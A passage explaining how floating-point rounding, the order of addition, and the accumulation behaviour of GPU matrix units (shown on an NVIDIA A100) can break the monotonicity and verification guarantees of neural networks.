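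Rounding can cause large violations in a network designed to exploit it. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose activation leaves its input unchanged. In exact arithmetic, such a network can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, which is always convex. In floating-point arithmetic, for any function on a bounded region, some network of this kind can match the function's rounded values, even if the function is far from convex.

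### When the hardware adds in a different way

Monotonicity can also fail if the order of addition changes between two evaluations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. Adding 0.9 and 1 first and then 16,777,216 gives 16,777,218. If 0.9 rises to 1 but the computer starts with the large number, each 1 is lost to rounding and the sum falls to 16,777,216, even though the input rose. Parallel hardware often changes the order. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier that is correct for exact arithmetic may not cover every output of the deployed network, because the order and precision of the network's calculations vary.

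Some chips can violate monotonicity even when the order is fixed. Their matrix units add several numbers at once, line them all up with the largest, and drop any digits that don't fit. Mikaitis proves that such a unit can fail to be monotone with four or more terms and demonstrates this on an NVIDIA A100, adding eight ones to a larger number:

| Larger number | Exact sum | A100 result |
|---|---|---|
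| 33,554,430 | 33,554,438 | 33,554,436 |
| 33,554,432 | 33,554,440 | 33,554,432 |

Raising one term by 2 lowers the result by 4. The raised term is a power of two, where the spacing between stored numbers doubles, so the unit drops all eight ones. In the first sum, it keeps them until the final rounding. Every weight in this calculation is positive, so a layer with non-negative weights can violate monotonicity on this chip. The violation is about one part in eight million, but a program that relies on exact order could give a wrong answer.

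*Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructed the arithmetic of NVIDIA's Ampere chips, which include the A100, and found the same delayed adjustment and dropped digits. Newer chips may differ, and Mikaitis had not tested the H100. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) recounts experiments in which the H100 kept 26 bits during addition, compared with 25 on the A100. The extra bit makes the dropped amounts smaller but doesn't by itself restore monotonicity. NVIDIA's matrix units generally follow no numerical standard, as *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) points out, so results can differ between generations and manufacturers. For future chips, Mikaitis suggests clearing the lowest bits whenever a running sum crosses a power of two, or using an adder that rounds after every step.
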